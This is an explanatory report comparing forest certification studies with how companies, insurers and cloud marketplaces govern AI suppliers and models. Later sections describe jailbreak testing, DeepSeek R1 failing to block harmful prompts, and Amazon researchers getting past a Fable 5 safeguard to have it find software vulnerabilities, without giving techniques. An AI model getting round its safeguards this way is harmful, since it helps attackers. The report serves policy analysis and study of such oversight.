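### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing forests with and without certificates can overstate the effect of certification because of selection bias. If well-managed forests are more likely to get certified, certified forests will look better even if the certificate changed nothing.

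Suppose remote forests lose 0.2 percent of their trees a year and forests near towns lose 1 percent, whether or not they are certified. If 80 percent of certified forests are remote but only 20 percent of uncertified ones are, certified forests lose an average of 0.36 percent a year and uncertified ones lose 0.84 percent. Certification appears to have cut the loss by more than half, although it had no effect.

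Researchers can reduce this bias by matching each certified forest with uncertified ones of similar size, location and terrain. Matching works only for characteristics that somebody has recorded, and a manager's skill or attitude is rarely among them. If there are data from before certification, researchers can also compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

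Here C is the rate of forest loss in certified forests, U is the rate in uncertified ones, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after certification. Any constant difference between the two groups cancels out. The method assumes that without certification the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

In Indonesia, clearing for oil palm fell about as much in plantations linked to mills whose owners had not promised to stop deforestation as in those whose owners had. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* reports that the rate fell from 7.10 percent a year in 2001–2012 to 0.48 percent in 2018–2020 where owners had made a promise, and from 7.12 to 0.62 percent where they had not. The difference between the two falls is 0.12 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance. A company that had made a promise could still truthfully report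 that clearing in its plantations had fallen by 93 percent and almost stopped.

### Wildlife in Central Africa

Hunters use the roads that loggers build, so a forest can lose most of its large animals even when it keeps nearly all its trees. FSC-certified companies have to address this, so they close old logging roads, forbid the transport of wild meat, give workers and their families access to other meat, and send out rangers.

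Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues tested whether these measures help by setting up 474 camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2021 (*FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, 2024). They paired each of seven FSC-certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest, and placed the cameras at similar distances from roads, rivers and villages. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs, in which the researchers identified 55 mammal species.

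| Mammals | Encounter rate in FSC concessions, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| All | 1.5 times as high |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

The cameras recorded forest elephants 2.5 times as often in the FSC concessions. Hunting is a plausible explanation, since hunters prefer larger animals, which also breed more slowly. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

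These are large differences, but the study has no data from before certification. The pairing controls for location but not for differences between companies. Companies that chose FSC may already have been stricter about hunting, so certification may not have caused the differences. Some of the elephants may also have moved in from more dangerous concessions nearby, so the gain for the whole population could be smaller than the ratio suggests. The comparison includes only 14 concessions, though the result for animals over 10 kilograms was consistent in all seven pairs.

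The rules probably explain some of the difference, because they target hunting directly and auditors check compliance every year. How much they explain is unknown.

### Deforestation in certified forests

Blackman and colleagues had better data for separating the effect of certification from existing differences between the forests that sought it and those that didn't. They followed 64 Mexican forests that had FSC certificates at some point and 2,946 that never did, using satellite images from 2001 to 2012. They matched each certified forest with the most similar uncertified ones in its region, then compared changes over time. They also tested for effects in the years just before certification, in different regions, and among forests that used selection logging, in which loggers cut only trees of a certain age and size.

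None of these tests showed an effect on deforestation. In the main matched comparison, certification was associated with 0.03 percentage points more clearing a year, with a standard error of the same size. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) reached the same conclusion in the published article, which has the same title.

Certification may still have reduced deforestation. The forests in the sample lost only about 0.11 percent of their area a year, which left little deforestation to prevent, and the margin of error includes a reduction of roughly a quarter. The satellite data also could not show whether loggers were doing less damage to the forest that remained. But the result is evidence against the idea that FSC was saving large areas of Mexican forest.

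Results from Indonesia are more favourable. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared FSC-certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation by an estimated 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but increased perforation (small clearings inside otherwise unbroken forest) by an average of 4 square kilometres. Perhaps certification had more effect in Kalimantan because there was more deforestation to prevent, but two studies are too few to tell.

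Indonesian palm oil producers mostly certified older plantations that had little forest left to protect. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) compared plantations with and without certificates from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, using data from 2001 to 2015 on about 188,000 square kilometres of plantations. It estimated that certification cut deforestation by about a third, but found no detectable effect on fires or peatland clearing.

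Cutting the deforestation rate by a third therefore saved little forest. A plantation with 100 hectares of forest saves 3 hectares if it clears 6 percent in a year instead of 9 percent. One with 10,000 hectares of forest would save 300, but it would also give up far more land it could have planted, so it has more reason not to join.

The Roundtable's rules at the time did not forbid all deforestation, and Carlson told Mongabay (2017) that they were not enough for companies that had promised to end it. The Roundtable adopted much stricter rules in late 2018, so these results may not apply to palm oil certified since then.

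### Comparisons between countries

Studies of certification's effect on whole countries have had mixed results. Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that countries with more FSC- or PEFC-certified forest lost less canopy between 2013 and 2023. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* reports no significant association across more than 113 countries between 2005 and 2019. However, FSC highlights a study of 70 countries by Boubacar and Sissoko, who concluded that FSC certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover between 2000 and 2021, especially in lower-middle-income countries.

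Certification's effect is probably too small to detect reliably in national figures. If 10 percent of a country's forest is certified, and certification cuts the loss there by a third, the national loss falls by about 3 percent. Worldwide canopy loss varied between 21 and 32 million hectares a year over the period Taylor and colleagues studied, so a 3 percent change would be easy to miss. They acknowledge that losses might have been larger without certification. But if the aim was to stop deforestation, a 3 percent reduction would be a modest result for three decades of work.

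## What companies require of their AI suppliers

Some companies already buy AI on terms like those B&Q set for timber. Microsoft, which buys AI as well as selling it to other businesses, requires its AI suppliers to have an outsider check how they manage their systems. Its purchasing software blocks orders to suppliers that have not done so.

### Microsoft's supplier programme

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme covers companies that handle Microsoft's data or provide it with AI. In October 2024 Microsoft added an AI section, Section K, to the rules these suppliers must follow. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the section contained 18 requirements.

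Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) explains the current rules, version 12. A supplier first fills in a profile of the work it wants to do and the data it will handle. If it provides AI, it must declare that it complies with the rules, including Section K, and then prove that it complies with that section. To prove this, it can either pay for an independent assessment or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it must also pay for.

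A supplier that completes these steps gets a "Green" status. One that misses the 90-day deadline turns "Red", gets no new orders for work the programme covers, and may lose its account in Microsoft's payment system. Suppliers repeat the process every year, and according to Microsoft's *SSPA*, new suppliers cannot start work until they have finished it.

WWF had to decide whether to expel buyer-group members that missed their targets, and it rarely expelled any. Microsoft's software blocks an order if the supplier's certificate is missing, so a manager who likes the supplier cannot overlook the problem. But the assessor's letter may not mention any failures, because the supplier has to correct them before submitting it. Microsoft learns that the supplier eventually passed, but not how serious any initial failures were.

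Microsoft (2026) lists 13 requirements in the current Section K. A supplier must have a plan for telling Microsoft about failures, including how long it would take to restore an earlier version of the system or switch off a feature. It must log hallucinations and reported misuse, and document its defences against well-known attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). If a system turns out to be unsuitable for one of its intended uses, the supplier must either withdraw that use and tell its customers, fix the problem, or stop using the system.

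In Section K, Microsoft also asks suppliers to state the acceptable range of error for each use, but lets them set the figure. A company selling invoice-sorting software could declare that misfiling 2 percent of invoices is acceptable, while a competitor declares 10 percent. Both would comply, though Microsoft could compare the figures and choose the better product.

### What changed in 2026

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) describes the previous rules, version 11. Version 12 covers more suppliers but requires less of some of them.

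| | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers covered | Companies that publish an AI system | Also companies that install, integrate or run one |
| Proof required because of the AI | Assessments or certificates covering privacy, security and AI | A Section K assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| AI for "sensitive uses", such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate compulsory | Same choice as for other AI |
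| Who may assess Section K | Assessors on Microsoft's preferred list | Any qualified assessor |
| Red teaming | Required | Not required |
| Prohibited practices | No separate rule | Supplier may not build or use AI for them |

The first change matters most for companies in the middle of the supply chain. Suppose a consultancy sets up a chatbot for Microsoft using another company's model. Under version 11 it could answer "no" when asked whether it supplied AI, but now it needs its own assessment or certificate. In Section K, Microsoft also asks for information about the model's architecture and training data, which the consultancy can get only from the model's developer. It therefore has to pass some of Microsoft's demands up the chain, as B&Q's importers did with B&Q's. But a large developer can decline to answer a small consultancy, which is only a minor customer.

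The loss of red teaming is harder to defend. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's rules (2024) required suppliers to do this and to deal with any vulnerabilities before deployment. Schellman, an audit firm that carries out these assessments, reports in *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) that version 12 removed the requirement. It describes the new version as mostly a consolidation, which seems right for several other items, but no other requirement in Section K obliges a supplier to have anyone attack its system. The old rule was fairly weak, since it set no minimum for the testers' skill or the length of testing.

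Microsoft may not have weakened the programme much when it stopped requiring the certificate for sensitive uses. Section K is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, so Microsoft could well learn more from an assessment against Section K. The guide does not explain the change. Too few suppliers may have had the certificate, in which case the change would resemble B&Q's decision to accept more schemes when FSC timber was scarce.

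### Whether the programme covers frontier developers

Microsoft's definition of an AI publisher includes companies that provide large language models, so on paper the programme covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. How it applies to them in practice depends on the way Microsoft brings a model into its products, and Microsoft distinguishes three arrangements.

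| Arrangement | Example | Who handles the customer's data | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft runs the model | OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| The provider is a "subprocessor" | Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant | The provider, on Microsoft's behalf | Microsoft's |
| The provider is an "independent processor" | xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents | The provider | The provider's own |

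The evidence is clearest for subprocessors. Microsoft puts every subprocessor through the supplier programme before taking it on, and the 2026 guide requires each one to have an independent assessment every year. Microsoft says Anthropic's models became available on these terms on 7 January 2026. Its customers had previously used them under Anthropic's own terms. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor in June 2026 for some Copilot services, which can now run on OpenAI's own computers.

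So two of the leading developers have had to satisfy Microsoft's purchasing rules, but the rules may not have changed how either company works. Outsiders cannot see what the assessors found, because suppliers send their results to Microsoft's private portal, whereas FSC keeps a database that anyone can search. Anthropic had also held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a year before it became a subprocessor, and could presumably have used it to satisfy the check on Section K. It may therefore not have had to change its practices to pass that check, like a forest that already met the standard when the retailer asked.

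xAI shows how a developer can reach Microsoft's customers without accepting Microsoft's terms. Shastri, a Microsoft product manager, explained when Grok 4.1 Fast arrived in Copilot Studio that xAI's own contract would govern its use. The model was off by default, and a customer's administrator had to choose to turn it on. Microsoft says it applies its own safety evaluations to all the AI services it integrates, so xAI's model presumably had some scrutiny. But the published rule about passing the supplier programme applies to subprocessors. For independent processors, Microsoft's policy works more like Home Depot's preference for certified wood, because the customer can still have the other product.

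Purchasing requirements may not influence the developers of open-weight models. Microsoft includes Fireworks AI, which runs such models, among its examples of subprocessors. An assessment of Fireworks would examine how it runs the models. But a developer who published a model's weights for anyone to download may have no contract with Fireworks or Microsoft, and would lose no sale by ignoring their requirements.

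### What ISO/IEC 42001 examines

Microsoft accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it considers the standard a close match for Section K. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text unchanged. A company that wants a certificate has to do roughly the following:

1. It decides which parts of its business and which AI systems to include.
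2. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
3. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, then assesses the risks of its systems against them.
4. It assesses how each system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse.
5. It chooses controls to deal with the risks. The standard lists 38, and the company may leave out any of them if it records a justification.
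6. It audits itself at planned intervals, and its managers review the results and correct failures.

An outside auditor then checks that the company does all this. The controls include checks on the quality of training data, event logs, and a way for staff to report concerns. Almost all of them require the company to define, document or assess something.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets no threshold for what a model may do. Suppose two developers each find that a new model can break into poorly defended computer networks. One has a rule against releasing such a model and cancels the launch. The other decides the risk is acceptable if it monitors users, and releases the model. Both can hold the same certificate if they followed their own procedures. The standard requires a designated manager to approve the risk that remains after the controls, but it doesn't limit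 how large that risk may be.

Still, the second developer would have had to write down the risk, decide what to do about it and record a manager's approval. That makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of the problem. A company that had never considered how people might misuse its product would have to start, which could be an improvement for a small software firm. The requirement is likely to matter less at a frontier developer that already employs people to study misuse.

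A company can also choose which parts of its business to certify, and the standard then treats those parts as the whole organisation. A developer could certify the department that sells a chatbot to businesses and leave out the one that trains new models, much as Braecroft Timbers certified only two of its five sawmills. Buyers have to read the scope statement to know what a certificate covers.

The standard does lead companies to make some demands of their own suppliers. One of its controls calls for a process to ensure that suppliers' products and services fit the company's approach to responsible AI. But each company defines its own approach, so a developer with ten certified customers could receive ten different sets of questions. Under FSC's chain-of-custody rules, by contrast, every firm along the chain works to the same standard.

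### Who holds a certificate

Several leading AI companies and cloud providers have certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to get one. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services had announced a certificate covering four of its services, including Bedrock, which offers customers models from several developers. Microsoft and Google also hold certificates for some of their AI services.

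Among business software companies, Salesforce has a certificate covering its Agentforce agents, its Einstein AI platform and the AI features in its messaging service Slack. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has announced a certificate for its AI management system.

Anthropic wrote that its certificate provided "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks, which fairly describes what an auditor checks under this standard. The announcement also mentions "rigorous testing" to verify that systems behave as intended. Readers could easily overestimate what the standard requires here, since each company defines its own tests.

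Like the first producers to get FSC certificates, these companies are large, and most of them already had staff to handle security audits.

### How many buyers ask for it

Salesforce called its certificate "a big deal" for Agentforce customers, so it evidently hoped the certificate would help sales. That is some evidence of demand, but sellers also advertise many things buyers never asked for.

Much of the confident writing about demand comes from companies that profit from certification. DQS, which certifies companies, writes that businesses offering AI are "increasingly asked by their customers" to show documented AI governance. iTeh, which published *Why ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Is Essential for Responsible AI Management in Modern Organizations*, sells copies of standards. These firms talk to many companies and may well be right that demand is rising. But "increasingly" could describe a rise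 from 1 percent of contracts to 3 percent, or from 10 percent to 60.

The contracts themselves would give better evidence, such as how many AI tenders mention ISO/IEC 42001, how many exclude bidders without it, and how often a supplier has lost a sale for lack of a certificate. Microsoft's rules are clear, but they cover only one very large buyer and make the certificate one of two options. No public count exists for buyers in general, so nobody can yet say that the certificate has become essential.

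Early in 2026 Microsoft did not offer Anthropic's models in its clouds for American government customers because the models had no certification under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

Demand may also grow because suppliers expect it to. The South African furniture makers got certified partly because they overestimated how strictly British retailers would enforce their deadlines. An AI supplier that reads auditors' claim that certification is essential may pay for it before any customer asks. If enough suppliers do so, buyers can start requiring the certificate without losing much choice, which would make the auditors' claim true.

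### The precedent of SOC 2

Something like this has already happened with SOC 2, an audit report on how well a company protects its customers' data. Software companies had often shown their customers a report called SAS 70, which accountants had designed for checking financial controls, and customers were using it as proof of security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants therefore introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for that purpose.

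No general law requires a company to have a SOC 2 report. American business customers came to expect one largely because it saved work, so no protests were needed to persuade them. A bank that buys software from 200 companies would otherwise have to send each of them a long questionnaire about passwords, backups and staff access, and then judge the answers. Each software company would have to fill in a different questionnaire for every bank. One report could replace much of this work, just as one FSC certificate could satisfy every DIY chain.

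An accounting firm examines the company's controls against published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company may add other areas, such as privacy or availability. In a "Type 1" report, the accountants judge whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a "Type 2" report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The report is detailed and lists any exceptions, so a careful customer can learn more from it than from a certificate.

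SOC 2 now counts towards other buyers' requirements. Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report with no auditor qualifications for the security section of its supplier rules, but not for Section K.

It is much less clear that SOC 2 reports have made companies more secure. A company preparing for its first audit usually has to fix obvious gaps, such as former employees who can still log in. But it chooses many of its own controls, and the accountants check that those controls work as described, not whether a skilled attacker could get past them. There is little good evidence on whether companies with reports suffer fewer breaches, and a simple comparison would run into the same selection bias as in forestry. SOC 2 is therefore a good precedent for how fast a voluntary audit can spread among business customers, but a poor one for what the audit achieves.

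### The harms that buyers pay to avoid

Business customers wanted SOC 2 reports because a supplier's security failure could cost them money. Microsoft's requirements follow a similar logic, since most of Section K concerns failures that would hurt Microsoft or its customers, such as leaked data, unreliable output, systems that nobody can switch off quickly, and disputes over liability. The ban on "prohibited practices" probably also serves a legal purpose, because the EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for the uses of AI it forbids.

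Version 11 covered somewhat more. Its list of sensitive uses included systems that could injure people or generate disinformation to influence elections. According to Schellman, version 12 removed the references to sensitive uses from Section K, along with a duty to disclose which groups of people a system might serve badly. The remaining requirements that protect the public are mostly general, such as addressing bias and ethical concerns.

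Insurance could give suppliers another reason to get their products tested. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It covers risks including security, reliability and harmful output. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which assesses the organisation, AIUC-1 requires repeated testing of the product. The company links the certificate to insurance against losses the agent causes, so the insurer could lose money if the tests are too easy. FSC's certifiers and SOC 2 auditors don't normally pay for damage caused by clients they passed.

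Other insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several other types of policy. A business whose policy no longer covers AI has good reason to ask its supplier for proof of insurance, and an insurer may then ask the supplier for proof of testing.

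However, an insurer cares about a loss only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose an AI agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a £2 million loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a £5 billion disaster, and the policy pays at most £10 million. On average, the ordinary loss costs the insurer £100,000 a year. The disaster costs it an average of £1,000 a year, although the average cost to everyone combined is £500,000. The insurer would therefore pay up to £50,000 a year for tests that halved the ordinary risk, but at most £1,000 a year to remove the risk of disaster.

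## Cloud marketplaces as gatekeepers for AI models

Insurers and individual customers each deal with a small part of the AI market, but a few cloud companies sell models to a very large number of businesses. They sell them through model marketplaces, which are cloud services that offer AI models from several developers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refused to list models that had not passed a particular safety test, any developer who wanted to sell through them would have to pass it. The three companies' published checks deal mostly with malicious software and security flaws, though Microsoft also reviews the models it sells directly.

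### How a model gets into a catalogue

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a marketplace called Bedrock. A developer can sell its model there itself or let AWS sell it. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own Claude models, so a customer who uses one agrees to Anthropic's contract. AWS sells the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and customers must also accept Alibaba's licence. The Qwen models are open-weight, so Alibaba would probably lose little if AWS refused to list them.

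Developers can also list a model in AWS Marketplace, Amazon's general software store. The developer registers as a seller, packages the model, scans the package for known security flaws and fixes any it finds, as AWS's *Preparing your product in SageMaker AI* explains. Once the product passes AWS's validation checks, only the developer and the accounts it has chosen can see it. According to AWS's *Machine learning product lifecycle*, the developer is responsible for testing the product at this stage and then making it public. The developer can later close the listing to new customers without cutting off existing users.

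Sellers can now create and manage listings without help from AWS support staff (AWS, 2025). A customer's copy of the model runs without network access, and the developer cannot see the customer's data. These restrictions are sensible protections against a faulty or malicious program, but a security scan cannot show how a model answers a request for help with a weapon.

Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, divides its catalogue of more than 1,900 models into two classes. Microsoft hosts and sells some models itself, including those from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and reviews them against its Responsible AI standards, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. The rest come from partners and the wider community. Microsoft classes these as "Non-Microsoft Products" in its terms, and their developers provide support. Customers can ask Microsoft to add a model.

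Google's catalogue, Model Garden, includes a curated list of partners' models that Google runs for its customers. Google Cloud scans the files of featured partners' models for authenticity. Model Garden also offers models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. Hugging Face and an outside scanner check these models for malware and exposed passwords or keys. Google blocks models they judge unsafe but only flags suspicious ones, which customers can still use.

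| Marketplace | Published checks | What customers must do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security scan and validation for listings in AWS Marketplace | For Claude, judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it |
| Microsoft Foundry | Responsible AI review of the models Microsoft sells | For other models, rely on the developer's support, which varies |
| Google Model Garden | Authenticity scan for featured partners, malware scan for Hugging Face models | Review suspicious models before using them |

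Of these checks, only Microsoft's review is clearly about a model's behaviour. It resembles a retailer's private code for timber more than FSC certification, because Microsoft sets the standard, carries out the review and decides what to publish.

A large customer can be stricter than the marketplace. Google lets an organisation approve the models it has vetted and block all others for its staff. A bank could use this control to allow only models with a particular certificate, but it would have to do the vetting itself.

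### Hugging Face

Hugging Face works more like a video-sharing site than a shop, because it does not approve each model before publication. It scans files automatically, publishes rules about content, and acts on complaints. Developers can also require users to request access or accept conditions before downloading a model.

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model he had trained on posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads, but by then people had copies that the company could not recall. A cloud provider that runs a model on its own computers can stop serving it, so even a late removal has some effect.

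A model that a stranger uploads to Hugging Face can reach a business through Google's catalogue after little more than a malware scan. Customers who take a listing as a sign of approval may therefore overestimate how thoroughly Google has checked the model.

### DeepSeek, Grok and the safety leaderboard

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Microsoft listed it nine days later and said it had put the model through red teaming, security reviews and automated tests of its behaviour, but its announcement did not include the results. AWS added R1 the next day and advised customers to use its optional filters.

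Around the same time, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. A cloud's filters might have stopped some. But without Microsoft's test results, customers could not tell whether its testers had missed the problem or had found it and decided that filters were enough. In May Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app. He also said Microsoft had changed the model it hosted to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain what it had changed.

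Microsoft was slower to offer xAI's Grok 4. It had begun selling Grok 3 in May 2025. In July, the version of Grok on the social network X praised Hitler, and xAI launched Grok 4 a day later. The Verge reported that Microsoft had become cautious and was offering the new model only to selected customers for testing. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available in late September. A delay of more than two months is a real penalty in this market, although xAI could sell the model directly throughout. Microsoft may have reacted to the public scandal as much as to its own tests.

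In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would add a safety ranking to Foundry's leaderboard, which already compared models on quality, cost and speed. The new scores would draw on ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The scores give customers information they would struggle to collect themselves, but a poor score does not exclude a model from Foundry.

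The weapons test also measures a model's knowledge, which tends to increase with its general ability. A weak model may therefore get a better safety score than a capable one that refuses every dangerous request. A customer choosing a model for office work has little reason to care about either score.

### When the developer sets the conditions

In June 2026 Anthropic made its own safety conditions part of the terms for using one of its models on AWS's cloud platform, Bedrock. It had released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with strong safeguards for general use. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. AWS said this would let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that would not be visible in a single conversation.

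Customers had reason to object, because their data would now leave AWS. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS had previously kept this data from developers, and that Bedrock had passed companies' procurement and legal reviews because of that guarantee.

By October the terms had changed, and AWS was keeping the data for up to 30 days and reviewing it itself, without sharing it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS (2026) also announced a system, built with Anthropic, that lets eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control. Customers' objections may well have contributed to these changes, since the new terms give back much of what they had lost. But the requirement for human review remained, so customers seem to have had more influence over who held their data than over the safety condition itself.

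Bedrock rejects every request to Fable 5 from a customer that has not agreed to the review. An organisation that cannot accept any data retention may apply for an exemption, but Anthropic decides who is eligible.

AWS can therefore already enforce conditions on access to a model automatically, as Microsoft's purchasing system does with conditions on its suppliers. But here the supplier wrote the rule and the customers had to comply, as in Gereffi's producer-driven chains. Anthropic applies such conditions to its most capable models wherever they are sold, so customers cannot avoid them by switching to another cloud.

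### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 became unavailable on every cloud three days after its release. Amazon researchers had found a way past one of its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called White House officials on the evening of 11 June to share the researchers' report, and at least five other companies contacted the administration. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), cites one unnamed source who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns.

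The next day the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the discovery was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including one from a Chinese competitor, could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary questions that defenders need AI to answer. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

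Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its comparison with other models is hard to dismiss. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but rejected harmless coding requests more often.

The case is mixed evidence that marketplaces can act as gatekeepers. Amazon's staff tested a model the company was selling and found a way around its safeguards, which is more scrutiny than any marketplace promises in its published listing conditions. But the government ordered the model's removal. Amazon has not explained its part, except to say that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

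The dispute also led to work on a shared standard. Anthropic is drafting a way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft uses four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

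By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because other models gave the same help. Cloud providers could use such ratings in their contracts, for example by requiring a developer to fix any jailbreak above a certain score within a week. Anthropic proposes much less than that. It sets out how it would respond to a severe jailbreak, and describes the industry-wide standard it wants as voluntary.

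### Earlier proposals for using intermediaries

Researchers suggested that companies between developers and users could help govern AI before cloud providers were doing much of this. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examined Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generating models. It argued that models are unusually hard to moderate because a model can contain illegal or harmful material and is also a tool with many possible uses. Moderators can check a video by watching it, but they cannot test everything people might do with a model.

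Gorwa and Veale found that the sites already used licences, access restrictions and automated scanning, and considered these measures useful but limited. The cloud catalogues now use all three. They have made less progress towards the careful, fair and proportionate oversight that Gorwa and Veale hoped platforms could provide, because developers and customers can rarely see why a cloud provider accepted one model and delayed another.

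*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, is mainly about a different point in the chain, the companies that rent out computing power for training very large models. It proposes that these companies secure their systems, keep records, verify what their customers are doing, and help governments enforce the rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs.

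Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to watch AI developers, acting as record keepers and verifiers. AWS plays a similar role when it reviews Fable 5 users on Bedrock, but it reviews people using a finished model, and does so under a contract with a developer.

Civitai shows how a company outside AI can force a marketplace to act. In May 2025 it banned models made to imitate real people, which some users had used to make sexual images without consent. Civitai, which was losing its ability to take card payments at the time, cited new laws and pressure from payment companies.

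### The example of card networks

Payment companies have used this kind of power to set security rules for two decades. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks introduced a common set of rules for protecting card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Merchants that accept cards must follow it. The largest need an annual outside assessment, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire instead.

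The card networks enforce the standard through the banks that process shops' payments. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can charge its bank, which passes the charge on to the shop under their contract. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards. A shop that disliked Visa's rules would gain little by moving to Mastercard, because both require the same standard.

Security failures also have a clear cost. When thieves use stolen card numbers, banks have to refund customers and replace cards, and investigators can often trace the theft to one company. Heartland, an American payment processor, had passed its assessment under the standard before hackers stole data on more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies, and Heartland agreed to pay banks that had issued Visa cards up to $60 million toward their losses.

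When an AI model fails, it usually costs the cloud much less. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. A customer that spent $200,000 on Claude in that period and lost $5 million because of bad output could claim at most $200,000. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no contract with the developer or the cloud, and might never learn which model was used. The marketplaces are few, like the card networks, but they do not have the same financial reason to be strict.

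### Investments, competitors and direct sales

Card networks do not own the shops they regulate, but the large cloud companies have invested in some of the developers whose models they sell. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, Google has also invested in it, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A cloud company that removes a leading model may lose sales and, if it has invested in the developer, reduce the value of its own investment.

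All three also make their own models, which creates the opposite temptation, to judge competitors more harshly. *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (Asharq Al-Awsat, July 2026) reported that Amazon was dropping most of its existing Nova models and concentrating on a new effort to build a frontier model. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 despite its investment in Anthropic. But a developer in Anthropic's position can reasonably ask whether a company that both sells its models and competes with them should also judge their safety. An independent auditor would avoid much of this problem.

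Competition also discourages clouds from refusing models, because each missing model gives customers a reason to use another cloud. In an interview for *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026), AWS's head of partnerships, Ruba Borno, said that Bedrock had over a hundred models and that no single one suited every customer. A cloud can also earn money from a model whose developer charges nothing. AWS, for example, charges customers a separate hosting fee.

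Suppose a developer sells $300 million of services a year through one cloud, which keeps 20 percent, and the cloud removes the model over a safety concern. If customers responsible for 80 percent of the spending follow the model to another cloud or buy it directly, and the rest choose a different model on the same cloud, the developer loses $60 million in sales. The cloud loses almost as much, $48 million, which is its 20 percent share of the $240 million in spending that left.

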